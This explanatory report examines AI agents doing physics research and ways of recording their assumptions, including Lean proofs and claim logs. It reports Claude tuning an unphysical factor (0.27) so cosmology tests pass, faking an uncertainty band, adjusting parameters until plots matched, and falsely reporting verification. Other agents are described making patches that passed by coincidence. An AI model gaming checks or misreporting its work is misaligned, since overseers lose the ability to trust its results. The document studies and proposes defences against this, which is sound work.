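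The damping depends on the square of the movement. Along the line of sight, the exponent is (1 + f)² times as large, or about 2.9 times. If damping leaves 80% of a wiggle across the line of sight, it leaves only about 52% along it. For directions in between, Nguyen (2026), in *Physics Is All You Need?*, gives the formula

Σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²]σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)σ_BAO²,

where μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, and σ_v² and σ_BAO² are two measures of the movement. At μ = 0 this is σ_v², and at μ = 1 it is (1 + f)²σ_v², as in the simple argument.

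### Thirty-three sessions of tuning

Nguyen, a cosmologist, supervised Claude Code for 12 working days and 57 sessions in spring 2026. The agent wrote about 2,100 lines of code to predict galaxy clustering and tested the code against an established program, CLASS-PT. CLASS-PT is itself an approximation. According to *Non-linear perturbation theory extension of the Boltzmann code CLASS* (2020), which introduced the program, the theory it uses is guaranteed to be highly precise only on scales larger than a certain limit.

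Nguyen documented 15 problems. The agent solved ten of them alone by comparing intermediate results with the reference, and two more after Nguyen noticed that a result had the wrong size. By session 24, the three spectra for true positions agreed with CLASS-PT to better than 1%.

The six spectra for redshift-based maps were wrong by 8% to 86%. Each is an average of the clustering over all directions, weighted by a different polynomial in μ. The agent's program calculated these averages using precomputed tables of coefficients. That works if the damping is the same in every direction, because the factor e^(−Σ²k²) can then be taken outside the average. If Σ depends on μ, the factor has to stay inside, and no finite table gives the exact result.

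The agent spent the next 33 sessions adjusting coefficients and adding terms. Each change improved one spectrum and made another worse. (By Nguyen's numbering this lasted until session 56, which leaves a single session for everything that followed, so the count may be rough.)

Nguyen first tried a general prompt, warning that the architecture "may be the wrong frame" and asking the agent to reconsider whether it could represent the physics at all. The agent reaffirmed its design and kept tuning. Nguyen then pointed out that damping in redshift-based maps depends on direction, which the design had missed, and proposed calculating the spectrum at a set of angles and averaging numerically. The agent made the change in one session. Errors fell to 1–2%, and were soon below 1% for four of the six spectra.

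In its first sessions, the agent had already found two branches in the CLASS-PT source code, one for each kind of damping, and had chosen the simpler one. That was reasonable at the time, but the agent never reconsidered the choice when the tests kept failing. Nobody tried pointing it to the other branch without explaining the physics, so that might have worked too. Nguyen now recommends that a person step in after five to ten sessions without steady progress, which would have ended the search around session 30.

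### A factor of 0.27

After the redesign, two spectra still failed by 1% to 2% near the wiggles. The agent traced this to the leading term in the calculation, in which the wiggles are multiplied by

e^(−x)(1 + x), with x = Σ²k².

It multiplied the correction in the bracket by a number α, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that α = 0.27 brought all nine spectra within 1% of the reference. It then committed the change, with every test passing.

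This correction is unphysical because the theory does not leave α free. The bracket prevents the first part of the damping from being counted twice, since other terms in the calculation already contain it. For small x, e^(−x)(1 + x) is about 1 − x²/2, so the term proportional to x cancels. With αx in the bracket, −(1 − α)x is left over. At α = 0.27, 73% of the double counting remains.

Fitting α to data was wrong because α didn't represent any physical effect. The same calculation has other free parameters, but each represents a specific effect, such as that of small-scale physics that the theory can't describe.

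A written rule had prohibited fudge factors from the start. Nguyen says the agent followed the letter of the rule because it presented α as a parameter within an existing formula. That seems too generous, because the rule as Nguyen describes it rejects any multiplicative correction tuned to make a test pass, and α was such a correction.

Nguyen caught it by asking what α corresponded to in the derivation, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that it was in neither. Nguyen also set α to 0, which pushed some errors above 1%, and took this as a sign that α was compensating for a defect elsewhere. This test is weak on its own, because removing a genuine term would also increase the error. Setting α to 1, the value the theory requires, is more informative. It brings back the original failure, so something else in the formula must be wrong.

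The actual mistake was in the leading term, which still used the same damping in every direction. Moving it inside the average over angles took three lines of code, and all nine spectra then passed without any tuned number. The unphysical correction had lasted about 50 minutes.

### How varied conditions can expose a tuned number

A simplified version of the problem shows why α could pass and how a test might detect it. This version includes only waves along the line of sight, with x = 0.2. The correct formula has (1 + f)²x wherever the simpler one has x. At f = 0.7, the two formulas give the same answer if α is 0.41 in the simpler one. The table keeps α at 0.41 and changes f.

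| Growth rate f | Wiggle left, correct formula | Wiggle left, α = 0.41 | Tuned formula off by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 88.5% | −4% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 83.7% | 88.5% | +6% |

A test at f = 0.7 can't detect the problem, however many wavenumbers it covers. Changing f exposes it only if the tolerance is tight enough. The wiggles make up roughly 5% of the total signal, so an error of 4% to 6% in their size changes the spectrum by only 0.2% to 0.3%, which would still pass a test with a 1% tolerance.

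This may be partly why Nguyen's tests with varied cosmologies did not catch 0.27, even though they were in use from the beginning. It would help to compare the wiggles separately from the smooth part of the spectrum, and to vary whatever the tuned number might be standing in for. Nguyen also suggests automatically setting every tuned coefficient to an extreme value before each commit.

Nguyen concludes that whether the code could be trusted depended more on the supervision than on the model's capability. The supervision clearly mattered, but a single project with one family of models can't show whether it mattered more than capability. Nguyen also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the record contains no cases in which the supervisor's instinct was wrong.

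### A series that fails at one point

The particle-physics project had no finished program to compare with. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 in the last two weeks of December 2025 and described the work in an article for Anthropic in March 2026. The subject was the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris produced when an electron and a positron annihilate. It is 0 when the debris flies out along one line and 1 when it spreads evenly in all directions.

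Physicists calculate how often each value of C occurs as a series in the strong coupling α_s, which is about 0.118 at the energy of much of the best data. They keep the first few terms and assume that each is much smaller than the one before. The first term describes three particles. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are their energies divided by half the total,

C = 6(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) / (x₁x₂x₃).

For three particles, C is largest when their energies are equal, at C = 3/4, so the first term drops abruptly to zero there. Four particles can exceed 3/4, but the term that describes them contains ln²c, where c = (8/3)(C − 3/4), which grows without limit as C approaches 3/4 from above. This term is meant to be a small correction, but with the coefficients in the finished paper, Schwartz's *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), its leading part is 19% of the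 height of the drop when C is 0.1 above 3/4 and 140% when C is 0.01 above.

Resummation remedies this by adding up the largest logarithms from every term in the series. It requires a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into separate factors for the initial collision, each jet of particles and soft (low-energy) radiation.

Schwartz picked a problem suitable for a second-year graduate student, with a method known in outline and an answer an expert could check. When he asked for the whole paper in one prompt, every leading model failed. He then split the job into 102 tasks and gave Claude only text instructions. Within three days, Claude produced a 20-page draft that looked professional, with plots in which theory and simulation agreed.

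### A borrowed formula and a plot that was too good

The factorization formula in the draft was wrong, and everything later in the paper depended on it. Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz also missed the error at first because the formula looked natural. Finding the problem took hours, but Claude fixed it once it was told, in a short prompt, that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it needed to derive a new jet function from first principles.

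The draft also stated, without a derivation, that soft radiation raises C in proportion to its energy. The definition of C shows what is missing. C equals 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁), where the three λ's add up to 1 and describe how the momentum is spread over three perpendicular directions. For three equal jets in a plane they are ½, ½ and 0. A soft particle with energy ω and momentum k_x out of the plane turns the 0 into k_x²/(ωQ), where Q is the total energy. To first order, C then rises by

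δC = (3/2) · k_x²/(ωQ).

C rises quadratically with a particle's momentum out of the plane. A particle with 1% of the total energy raises C by 0.015 if it leaves at right angles to the plane, by a quarter of that if it leaves at 30 degrees to the plane, and by almost nothing if it stays in the plane. The rule in the draft did not depend on direction. Claude found the quadratic form when Schwartz told it to start from scratch, though GPT had to solve the integral that followed. A borrowed jet function would also fail, because the usual one depends on the total invariant mass of a jet, while near C = 3/4 only the momentum out of the plane matters.

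Claude faked the uncertainty band. Physicists estimate the effect of the terms they have left out by varying arbitrary energy scales in the calculation and seeing how much the result changes. Schwartz had asked Claude to vary the scales for the collision, the jets and the soft radiation. Claude judged the variations for the collision too large and left them out, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. Elsewhere it had changed parameters until plots matched. The correct plot in the finished paper looks similar to the faked one, so nobody could have told them apart by eye.

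Standard cross-checks in the field exposed most of the other errors. For example, the final result must not depend on the arbitrary scales, up to the accuracy of the calculation, and expanding the resummed formula in powers of α_s must give back the known terms. Each check revealed bugs. Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks to make, but Claude then did each one in about five minutes. Schwartz thinks a student might need two weeks for each.

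Some checks were worthless, though. Claude said it had verified results when it hadn't, and one of its verification documents contained coefficients that were not in the paper. In another case, Claude replaced the resummed formula with the known terms multiplied by a single factor. This gives the right limit whenever the factor is 1, so a formula can pass a limiting-case check even if its physics is wrong. Asking other models helped, but Schwartz found a few places where Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed terms.

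The version of 7 January 2026 still contains at least one error. It gives a second formula for C as a sum over pairs of particles, with a prefactor of 3/2 and each pair counted once. For three equal jets this gives 3/8 instead of 3/4, so the prefactor should be 3. The error seems harmless, since the calculation of the shoulder starts from the other formulas.

The outcome was still very good. The paper has a new factorization theorem, which is rare, and makes predictions that experiments can test. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. Even if those estimates are off by a factor of two, the time saved is very large.

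### What each supervisor noticed

Nguyen had a reliable reference, so the first failure was obvious from the numbers. The numbers couldn't show that no choice of coefficients would work, but Nguyen saw this from knowing how the physics should depend on direction. Nguyen caught the factor of 0.27 by asking where it came from rather than how well it worked. Schwartz had only partial checks, such as a simulation and some older results, and the borrowed formula produced no visible failure, so he had to read the derivation closely to find the error.

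In both projects, finding the error was the hard part, and naming it was usually enough for Claude to fix it. General requests helped much less. The prompt to reconsider changed nothing in Nguyen's project, and Schwartz's repeated requests to check again turned up small errors but never led Claude to question the factorization formula. Claude could evidently apply the right physics once someone had pointed to it, much as small models in the atmospheric tests could use a formula once they had it.

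### Reports from the second half of 2026

Newer models have since overtaken those used in both cases. The closest later comparison is Lewis (2026), *CAMB 2*, which describes a major update to a standard cosmology program, written almost entirely with AI, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. The agents were consistently good at finding a minimal change that made a failing test pass, but much less reliable at finding the right change. Lewis had to reject some patches that met the accuracy target through a numerical coincidence.

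The workflow was meant to prevent this. One agent traced a failure to the lines of code that caused it, another wrote the patch, and a third, which could not edit the code, checked whether the patch was physically motivated and no broader than the problem. Lewis also ran the program on more than a hundred cosmological models and compared each run with one at higher accuracy settings.

CAMB 2 has many tuned numbers of its own, and these are legitimate. For instance, the agents tuned the point at which the program switches to a faster formula for certain functions, and accepted a handful of errors of up to 2 parts in 10,000. They measured those errors against a more exact method, and the program uses better methods where the faster formula fails. Measuring the error is enough to justify such a number because it only trades accuracy for speed, whereas the factor of 0.27 replaced missing physics,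 which no measurement at one point could justify.

In *Aether.jl*, Ho (2026) logs 60 sessions in which agents wrote a program for simulating gas and magnetic fields in space. Ho accepted the work unchanged in 20 sessions and intervened in the other 40. About 12 of those interventions were mainly over physics or numerical methods. In one session, an agent added a method for slow flows that passed the standard shock tests even though a missing pressure term cancelled its benefit. Shock tests involve fast flows, so they were poorly suited to detecting the error. Ho found it by comparing the algebra line by line with the original paper. Ho also personally approved every error tolerance, because an agent can make a test pass by loosening the tolerance.

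*Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (Lundstrum, 2026) is the nearest parallel to Schwartz's project. It reports three calculations of how the strong force affects particle decays, done with Claude Opus and Fable. The agents made few algebra mistakes. Their errors came from wrong assumptions where the instructions were loose. For example, they applied Fierz transformations too early. These identities rearrange the particles in an expression and hold only in exactly four dimensions, but the calculation temporarily uses a slightly different number of dimensions. This is the same kind of mistake as using a standard formula outside its range of validity.

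Lundstrum applied four overall checks to the first calculation, and each revealed a problem. After the agent fixed the problems, the results agreed completely with those of a collaborator who worked without Claude. A later, similar calculation took only hours because a new agent could reuse the instructions and code. That is encouraging, but it depends on good checks, and this kind of calculation has unusually many.

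Smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that these habits persist. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that strong models usually apply the right physics, but sometimes give a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question asks for. In one case from *Into the Unknown* (2026), an agent corrected a calculation in one place, left a plot that still used the old statistic, and declared the figure fixed. In *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026) writes that leading models still drift and make inconsistent choices during a research project, despite near-perfect scores on well-defined problems. None of these sources measures how often such problems occur in ordinary research, so they can't show how quickly the problems are becoming less common.

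Schwartz found in 2025 that Claude missed errors in its own work until someone pointed to them. However, Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that by November 2026 the physicist Andreas Karch was sending GPT-6 Astra one of his old papers a day to look for mistakes, and it had comments on nearly all of them. Karch had reason to try this because Astra had already found an error in a solution he wrote for a benchmark. Reviewing a finished paper is easier than questioning one's own approach halfway through a project, but a second model that can review papers well would be a much better check than the ones Schwartz had.

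## Whether models state their assumptions and how research can record them

Models often leave out their assumptions unless someone asks for them, even when their method is sound. Researchers have therefore built formats that make a model list what its result depends on. Writing the assumptions down makes the result much easier for human and AI reviewers to question, but a model can fill in the list without checking anything.

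### A sound method with an unstated assumption

The clearest count comes from outside the natural sciences. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) asked 11 models to write programs that predict risk from past records in child welfare, healthcare and employment.

In the child-welfare task, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child. The program should predict how likely a second report is within six months if nobody investigates. The records can't show this for investigated cases, because those families received services that may have lowered the risk. One sound solution is to train the program only on uninvestigated cases.

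That solution needs two assumptions. Every kind of case must include some that nobody investigated, or the program has to extrapolate. And among children with the same recorded features, the workers' decisions must be unrelated to the risk, which statisticians call conditional ignorability.

Suppose 100 children have identical records, but half of the calls about them sounded alarming, which the records don't show. Without an investigation, 40% of the children in the alarming calls and 20% of the others would be reported again, an average of 30%. If workers investigate every alarming call, the program learns only from the other calls and predicts 20% for everyone, including the children in the alarming calls, whose risk without an investigation is 40%.

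One version of the request told the models to train only on cases without an intervention, and nearly all the responses did so. Claude Opus 4.8, also one of the 11 models tested, then checked whether each response named at least one assumption that this method needs. The response didn't have to discuss whether the assumption was likely to hold.

| Responses that named an assumption | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models tested in September |
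|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| Healthcare | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Employment | 0.6% | 16.0% |
| All three | 2.4% (13 of 534) | 21.1% (95 of 450) |

Among the five newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of its 30 child-welfare responses, while the other four together did so in 25 of 120. In healthcare, all five together did so in only 17 responses, so even Opus 5.5 named an assumption in at most 17 of its 30.

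These low rates don't show that the models were careless. The request had already specified the method, and a human analyst with the same instructions might not have listed its assumptions either. When the request described only the setting and how people would use the predictions, 1,345 of the newer models' 1,350 responses used a suitable method, so a missing assumption is weak evidence of a bad method.

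When the request didn't include that description, the newer models often did the reverse. In 86 of 150 child-welfare responses, they explained that past decisions had distorted the data but wrote code that ignored the problem. 63 of those responses also warned that the predictions did not describe what the risk would be without an investigation. Such a warning is useful, like a warning that the true pH is higher than the stated one.

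### Counts from science and engineering

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on predicting the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. An AI judge then sorted the errors in the wrong answers into 16 types. One type is reasoning that relies on a significant unstated assumption with no support in the materials. The judge found this or another reasoning flaw in 87.4% of wrong answers on average, so the rate for unstated assumptions alone is at most that high and could be much lower. The figure also doesn't cover correct answers that rest on an unstated assumption.

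A study of engineering problems measured more directly whether models state their assumptions. Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, gave two models 696 problems with diagrams and required each solution to have eight labelled blocks, including one for assumptions. A judge model started each block at 10 points and deducted 2 for a minor error, 4 for a moderate one, 7 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. In one thermodynamics problem, failing to state that the surroundings were large counted as a moderate error.

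Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 7.9 for its assumptions and 5.7 for its final answers. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 5.9 and 3.4. Both models are weak by current standards, yet Gemini lost only about as many points on assumptions as it would for one minor error per solution. It also seems to have supplied nearly all the required blocks, since removing the penalty for missing ones barely changed its overall score. So a model can write reasonable assumptions when required to, though the low rates in the risk-prediction study might suggest otherwise.

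The scores depend heavily on the judge. Nine students largely agreed with the judge, but they saw its scores when they gave their own opinions, so their agreement is weak evidence that its scores are accurate. In a pilot study with an older Gemini model, the researchers counted 31 wrong or unjustified assumptions in heat and mass transfer problems. Many came from confusing a steady situation with a changing one.

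*AssumptionMiner* (2026) has a benchmark of 180 pieces of ordinary software code written by language models. Every task involved at least two assumptions that the model had not reported, and the average was 3.8. These were assumptions about things like data formats and error handling, and such assumptions rarely have a range of validity.

Lu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* that a model might expand a result in powers of a parameter without checking or stating that the parameter is small. This concern is plausible, but it is not a measured result. No one seems to have counted yet how often current models, unprompted, state the assumptions behind an approximation in physics or chemistry.

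### A sample record for the weak acid

Suppose a user asks for the hydrogen ion concentration in 0.1 mol/L acetic acid at 25 °C, to within 5%. A model uses the square-root shortcut and answers 1.34 × 10⁻³ mol/L. Its assumption record could look like this:

| Assumption | Condition | Computed value | Check | If false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the acid stays whole, so [HA] ≈ C | x/C is at most 5% | 1.3% | The quadratic gives 1.33 × 10⁻³, so the shortcut is 0.7% too high | [H⁺] is too high; use the quadratic |
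| Water supplies almost none of the H⁺ | Water's share is under 1% | Under a millionth of 1% | Kw/[H⁺] = 7.5 × 10⁻¹² mol/L | [H⁺] is too low; use the cubic |
| The ions barely affect one another, so Ka applies to concentrations | The effect on [H⁺] is under 5% | About 4% | Estimate from the Debye–Hückel law | [H⁺] is too low; correct Ka for the ions |

The third assumption is easy to overlook because the 5% rule doesn't cover it. Dissolved ions attract one another, which makes them slightly less reactive than expected from their concentrations. By the Debye–Hückel law, a standard estimate for dilute solutions, the effect here is about 4%, around six times the error that the 5% rule detects.

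Those two errors have opposite signs, so the answer is between 3% and 4% too low, which is still acceptable. If they had the same sign, they would add up to almost the full 5%. Limiting the error on each line therefore doesn't limit the total error, so a longer record should also include an estimate of the combined error.

A reviewer can test the first line by dividing 1.34 × 10⁻³ by 0.1, without redoing the rest. If someone reuses the calculation at 0.0001 mol/L, the first value becomes 42% and fails its condition, while the other two lines still pass. The last column shows which way the answer would be wrong and what to do about it.

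The same format would have exposed some of the errors in earlier cases. For the graphene reactor, an entry for constant density would have required the ratio of the highest density to the lowest, which was 4.24 when it should have been close to 1. An entry for the factor of 0.27 in the cosmology code would have required a source in the derivation, and there was none. The agent could still have invented a source, but that would have been easier to challenge than one number among 2,100 lines of code.

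### What a computer-checked proof makes explicit

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It accepts a proof only if the conclusion follows from the stated premises and from mathematics that Lean has already checked. If a proof relies on an unstated mathematical premise, Lean returns an error message.

Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, applied this to the Langmuir model, which predicts how much of a surface a gas covers. Let S be the concentration of empty sites on the surface, A the concentration of occupied ones and p the gas pressure. Molecules land at a rate k₁pS and leave at a rate k₂A. At equilibrium the two rates are equal, so A = KpS, where K = k₁/k₂. The occupied share is then

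θ = A/(S + A) = KpS/(S + KpS) = Kp/(1 + Kp).

On paper, the last step is a routine cancellation of S, but Lean rejects it without the premise that S is not zero, meaning that some sites are empty. Of the full proof's nine premises, four describe the physics, two define K and θ, and three rule out division by zero.

This strictness also catches slips. In the manuscript that Bobbin and colleagues first submitted, one equation had S in place of the total number of sites. Neither they nor the peer reviewers noticed the error, and a reader eventually found it. Lean would have rejected the equation immediately.

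BET theory extends the Langmuir model to many layers of molecules. One formula in the original 1938 paper requires a constant to equal the pressure at which the vapour condenses. The paper gives an argument for this, but Bobbin and colleagues had trouble turning it into valid logic, so they entered the equality as a premise, which lets readers of their proof see that it is an assumption.

A Lean proof records all the mathematical premises but can omit the physical assumptions behind them. For example, the Langmuir model assumes that all sites on the surface are equivalent, which is part of the justification for the landing rate k₁pS. Lean accepts the formula for the rate as a premise without justification, so the assumption about the sites never has to appear.

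Approximations need particular care. Suppose a chemist enters the weak-acid shortcut as an exact premise, C − x = C. Then x is 0, and the equilibrium equation x² = Ka·(C − x) gives Ka·C = 0, even though Ka and C are both positive. Anything follows from contradictory premises, so Lean would accept a proof that the pH is 14. The sound way is to prove a limit on the error. The equilibrium equation gives

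√(Ka·C) / x = 1 / √(1 − x/C),

so if at most 5% of the acid ionises, the shortcut is at most 2.6% too high. The premise is now a condition that the chemist can check, and the conclusion includes a tolerance.

A Lean statement can also mean something different from what its author intended. Lean defines the derivative of a function as zero wherever the true derivative doesn't exist. Bobbin and colleagues first tried to define a constant function as one whose derivative is zero, but a quantity that jumps from one value to another would then count as constant. They noticed this and required the motion to be smooth.

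### Premises that a person approves

In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) divide the work between an AI agent, Lean and a scientist. The agent proposes a model and its assumptions, then writes a proof of the answer, which Lean checks. The scientist reads only the assumptions and conclusions, and can send them back for revision.

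Two agents, built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, worked separately on four small problems, and the scientist eventually accepted all eight proofs. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long. The scientist had to read only 16 to 97 lines of each, or 6% to 23%, but sometimes had to review several versions.

One problem was to predict how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. Both agents used the lumped-capacitance model, with one temperature for the whole cup. In a room at 20 °C, the time is

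t = τ · ln(70/40) = 0.56τ,

where τ is the heat capacity divided by the rate of heat loss per degree. The Claude agent chose a 250 mL cup and ignored the heat stored in the mug itself, which gives about 22 minutes. The GPT agent included the mug and got 30 to 32 minutes for its main case. Lean accepted both, correctly, because each answer follows from its premises. Medvedev and colleagues describe both answers as correct, but nobody measured a cup of coffee, so this can only mean that the scientist found the premises acceptable.

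The GPT agent's formula also implies that the mug starts at 90 °C, but the published summary of its assumptions omits this. The mug's starting temperature can determine whether including it raises or lowers the cooling time. Adding a 300-gram ceramic mug to the Claude agent's cup raises the time from 22 minutes to about 28 if the mug starts hot, but lowers it to about 17 if the mug starts at room temperature, because the mug then quickly draws heat from the coffee.

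In another problem, the agents estimated the fish population of a simulated lake. Under its main assumption about how easily observers detect fish, the Claude agent proved that the average estimate lay between 5,870 and 5,880. The average was about 2,800 if fish were easier to detect and about 17,000 if they were harder to detect. The proof therefore narrowed the average to a range of ten fish, but uncertainty about detection could change it by thousands. An experimentalist made the same point, "but BET isn't accurate," after hearing about the BET proof from one of its authors.

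Medvedev and colleagues accept that a proof can't make its premises true, and they leave the scientist to judge the premises. This is the right division of labour, but it relies on the scientist judging independently. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which expert analysts followed their AI agent in 86% of choices, such as which outcome measures and comparison methods to use. The researchers had assigned the agents' preferences at random, so the experts were probably deferring in many cases. Showing the scientist the premises of two independent agents side by side might help, as it would have drawn attention to the mug in the coffee problem.

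### A permanent record for AI scientists

Most scientific arguments are not precise enough to be written in Lean. In *Symposium*, Pratt (2026) proposes a less formal record for research groups whose AI agents build on one another's work. An agent publishes an argument as a set of claims, each with a stated scope. Every claim must rest on evidence, on other claims or on a declared assumption.

Here, an assumption is a claim that the agent uses without presenting evidence. The agent must add a written rationale, which should explain the assumption's role in the argument and why it is plausible. Evidence can also come with a criterion that specifies what result would have counted against the claim.

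The argument as a whole must state its purpose, because evidence that justifies a cheap experiment may not justify a medical recommendation. This does much the same job as the 5% tolerance in the acid record. Nobody can alter a published entry, so an agent that changes its mind has to publish a correction, and readers can see both versions. (The quantum chemistry agent's log worked similarly, but covered only that agent's decisions.)

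Software can reject an assumption that has no rationale, but it can't determine whether a rationale is good. Pratt accepts this limit and argues that requiring an agent to write a rationale at least forces it to consider the question. That hope is reasonable, but the published examples are synthetic, and Pratt makes no claim about how well agents would do.

Ordinary publishing often requires less. A conference checklist reproduced in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) has an item on whether the authors give "the full set of assumptions" for each theoretical result. The answer was "not applicable" because that paper has no theoretical results. Another paper without theoretical results could give the same answer even if its simulation relied on a simplification.

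### Whether the stated reason was the real one

A model may give a reason that had no part in its decision, or describe a method that its code doesn't use. The older models in the Zhang and Coston study claimed to have estimated the intended risk, even though their code or explanation was wrong, in 8.1% of responses to the requests that described the setting. For the newer models this fell to 2 responses in 1,350, so the problem is shrinking fast, at least on this task.

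For many entries, the model's real reason doesn't matter. In the acid record, the shortcut is acceptable because x/C is 1.3%, whether the model calculated that before or after choosing the shortcut. But when an entry reports an action, such as a convergence test, it matters whether the model actually did it. Claude falsely reported verifying results in the particle-physics project, so a record should include the output of each test, not just a statement that it passed.

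Another remedy is to build the record of assumptions from the code. Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, do this for programs that analyse particle collisions. One agent traces each requested quantity back through the code to the original data and writes out the chain of definitions. Another compares that chain with the request and lists mismatches and hidden assumptions. For the agent that plots the pH of acetic acid, such a trace would show that [H⁺] comes from √(Ka·C) at every concentration, regardless of how the agent described its method. The tracing agent can make mistakes, but a person can check its chain against specific lines of code.

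### Deciding what to leave out

Any result depends on a huge number of assumptions, down to the laws of arithmetic, so a complete record is impossible, and a long one can be nearly useless. Hammad and Nojiri built a checker that looks for ambiguities in a request before any code is written. Of the 208 issues it raised, 47 were choices the user still had to make, and 143 were matters the request had already settled. With about three false alarms for every real issue, many users would stop reading. They ran their system on small models, so stronger models might do better.

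Pratt suggests listing assumptions that are essential to the argument and that someone in the field might dispute. For example, biologists now agree that the active form of the protein AKT1 can modify other proteins, so listing this would be clutter. The assumption that active AKT1 was present in a particular experiment is open to dispute and may belong on the list.

That rule works for experts, but the newcomer who simulated the graphene reactor would not have known that anyone might dispute constant density. A better rule for calculations is to list every simplification that could change the answer by more than the tolerance. Each field could add a short set of standard questions, such as whether the density is constant and whether the system has reached a steady state. Neither rule will identify assumptions nobody has thought of.

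### Plausible entries without checks

The most serious objection to recording models' assumptions is that language models are very good at writing text that looks like a careful record. The Columbia engineers gave reasons for discounting their tool's prediction, and a model can write equally plausible reasons in seconds. A reviewer who trusts such a record may be worse off than one who has no record and knows that nobody has checked the work.

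Writing things down can also make a model less accurate. Sehwag and colleagues found that background facts written by experts raised prediction accuracy by about 3 points on average, but accuracy usually fell when the models wrote their own background first. An agent that relies on its own unchecked list of assumptions might lose accuracy in the same way.

Asking models for explanations may also reduce the number of valid problems they solve. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested models on mechanics problems, some of which they had made impossible. They later retested four models with a new option to label a problem "flawed", and asked them to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. Because the retest introduced the label and the request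 for an explanation together, it is unclear which was responsible.

These are good reasons to distrust entries that contain only prose. An entry with a number and a formula is harder to fake because anyone can recompute the number. Spot checks also help, but they are better at exposing a model that often makes entries up than at finding a single false one. If 5 of the 20 entries in a record are false, a reviewer who recomputes 3 at random has a 60% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one entry is false, the chance is 15%.

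For calculations, making the check part of the program is even safer. The function that returns √(Ka·C) can also compute x/C and stop when it exceeds 5%. The agent that plots the pH would then get an error at about 0.0072 mol/L instead of a smooth but misleading curve.
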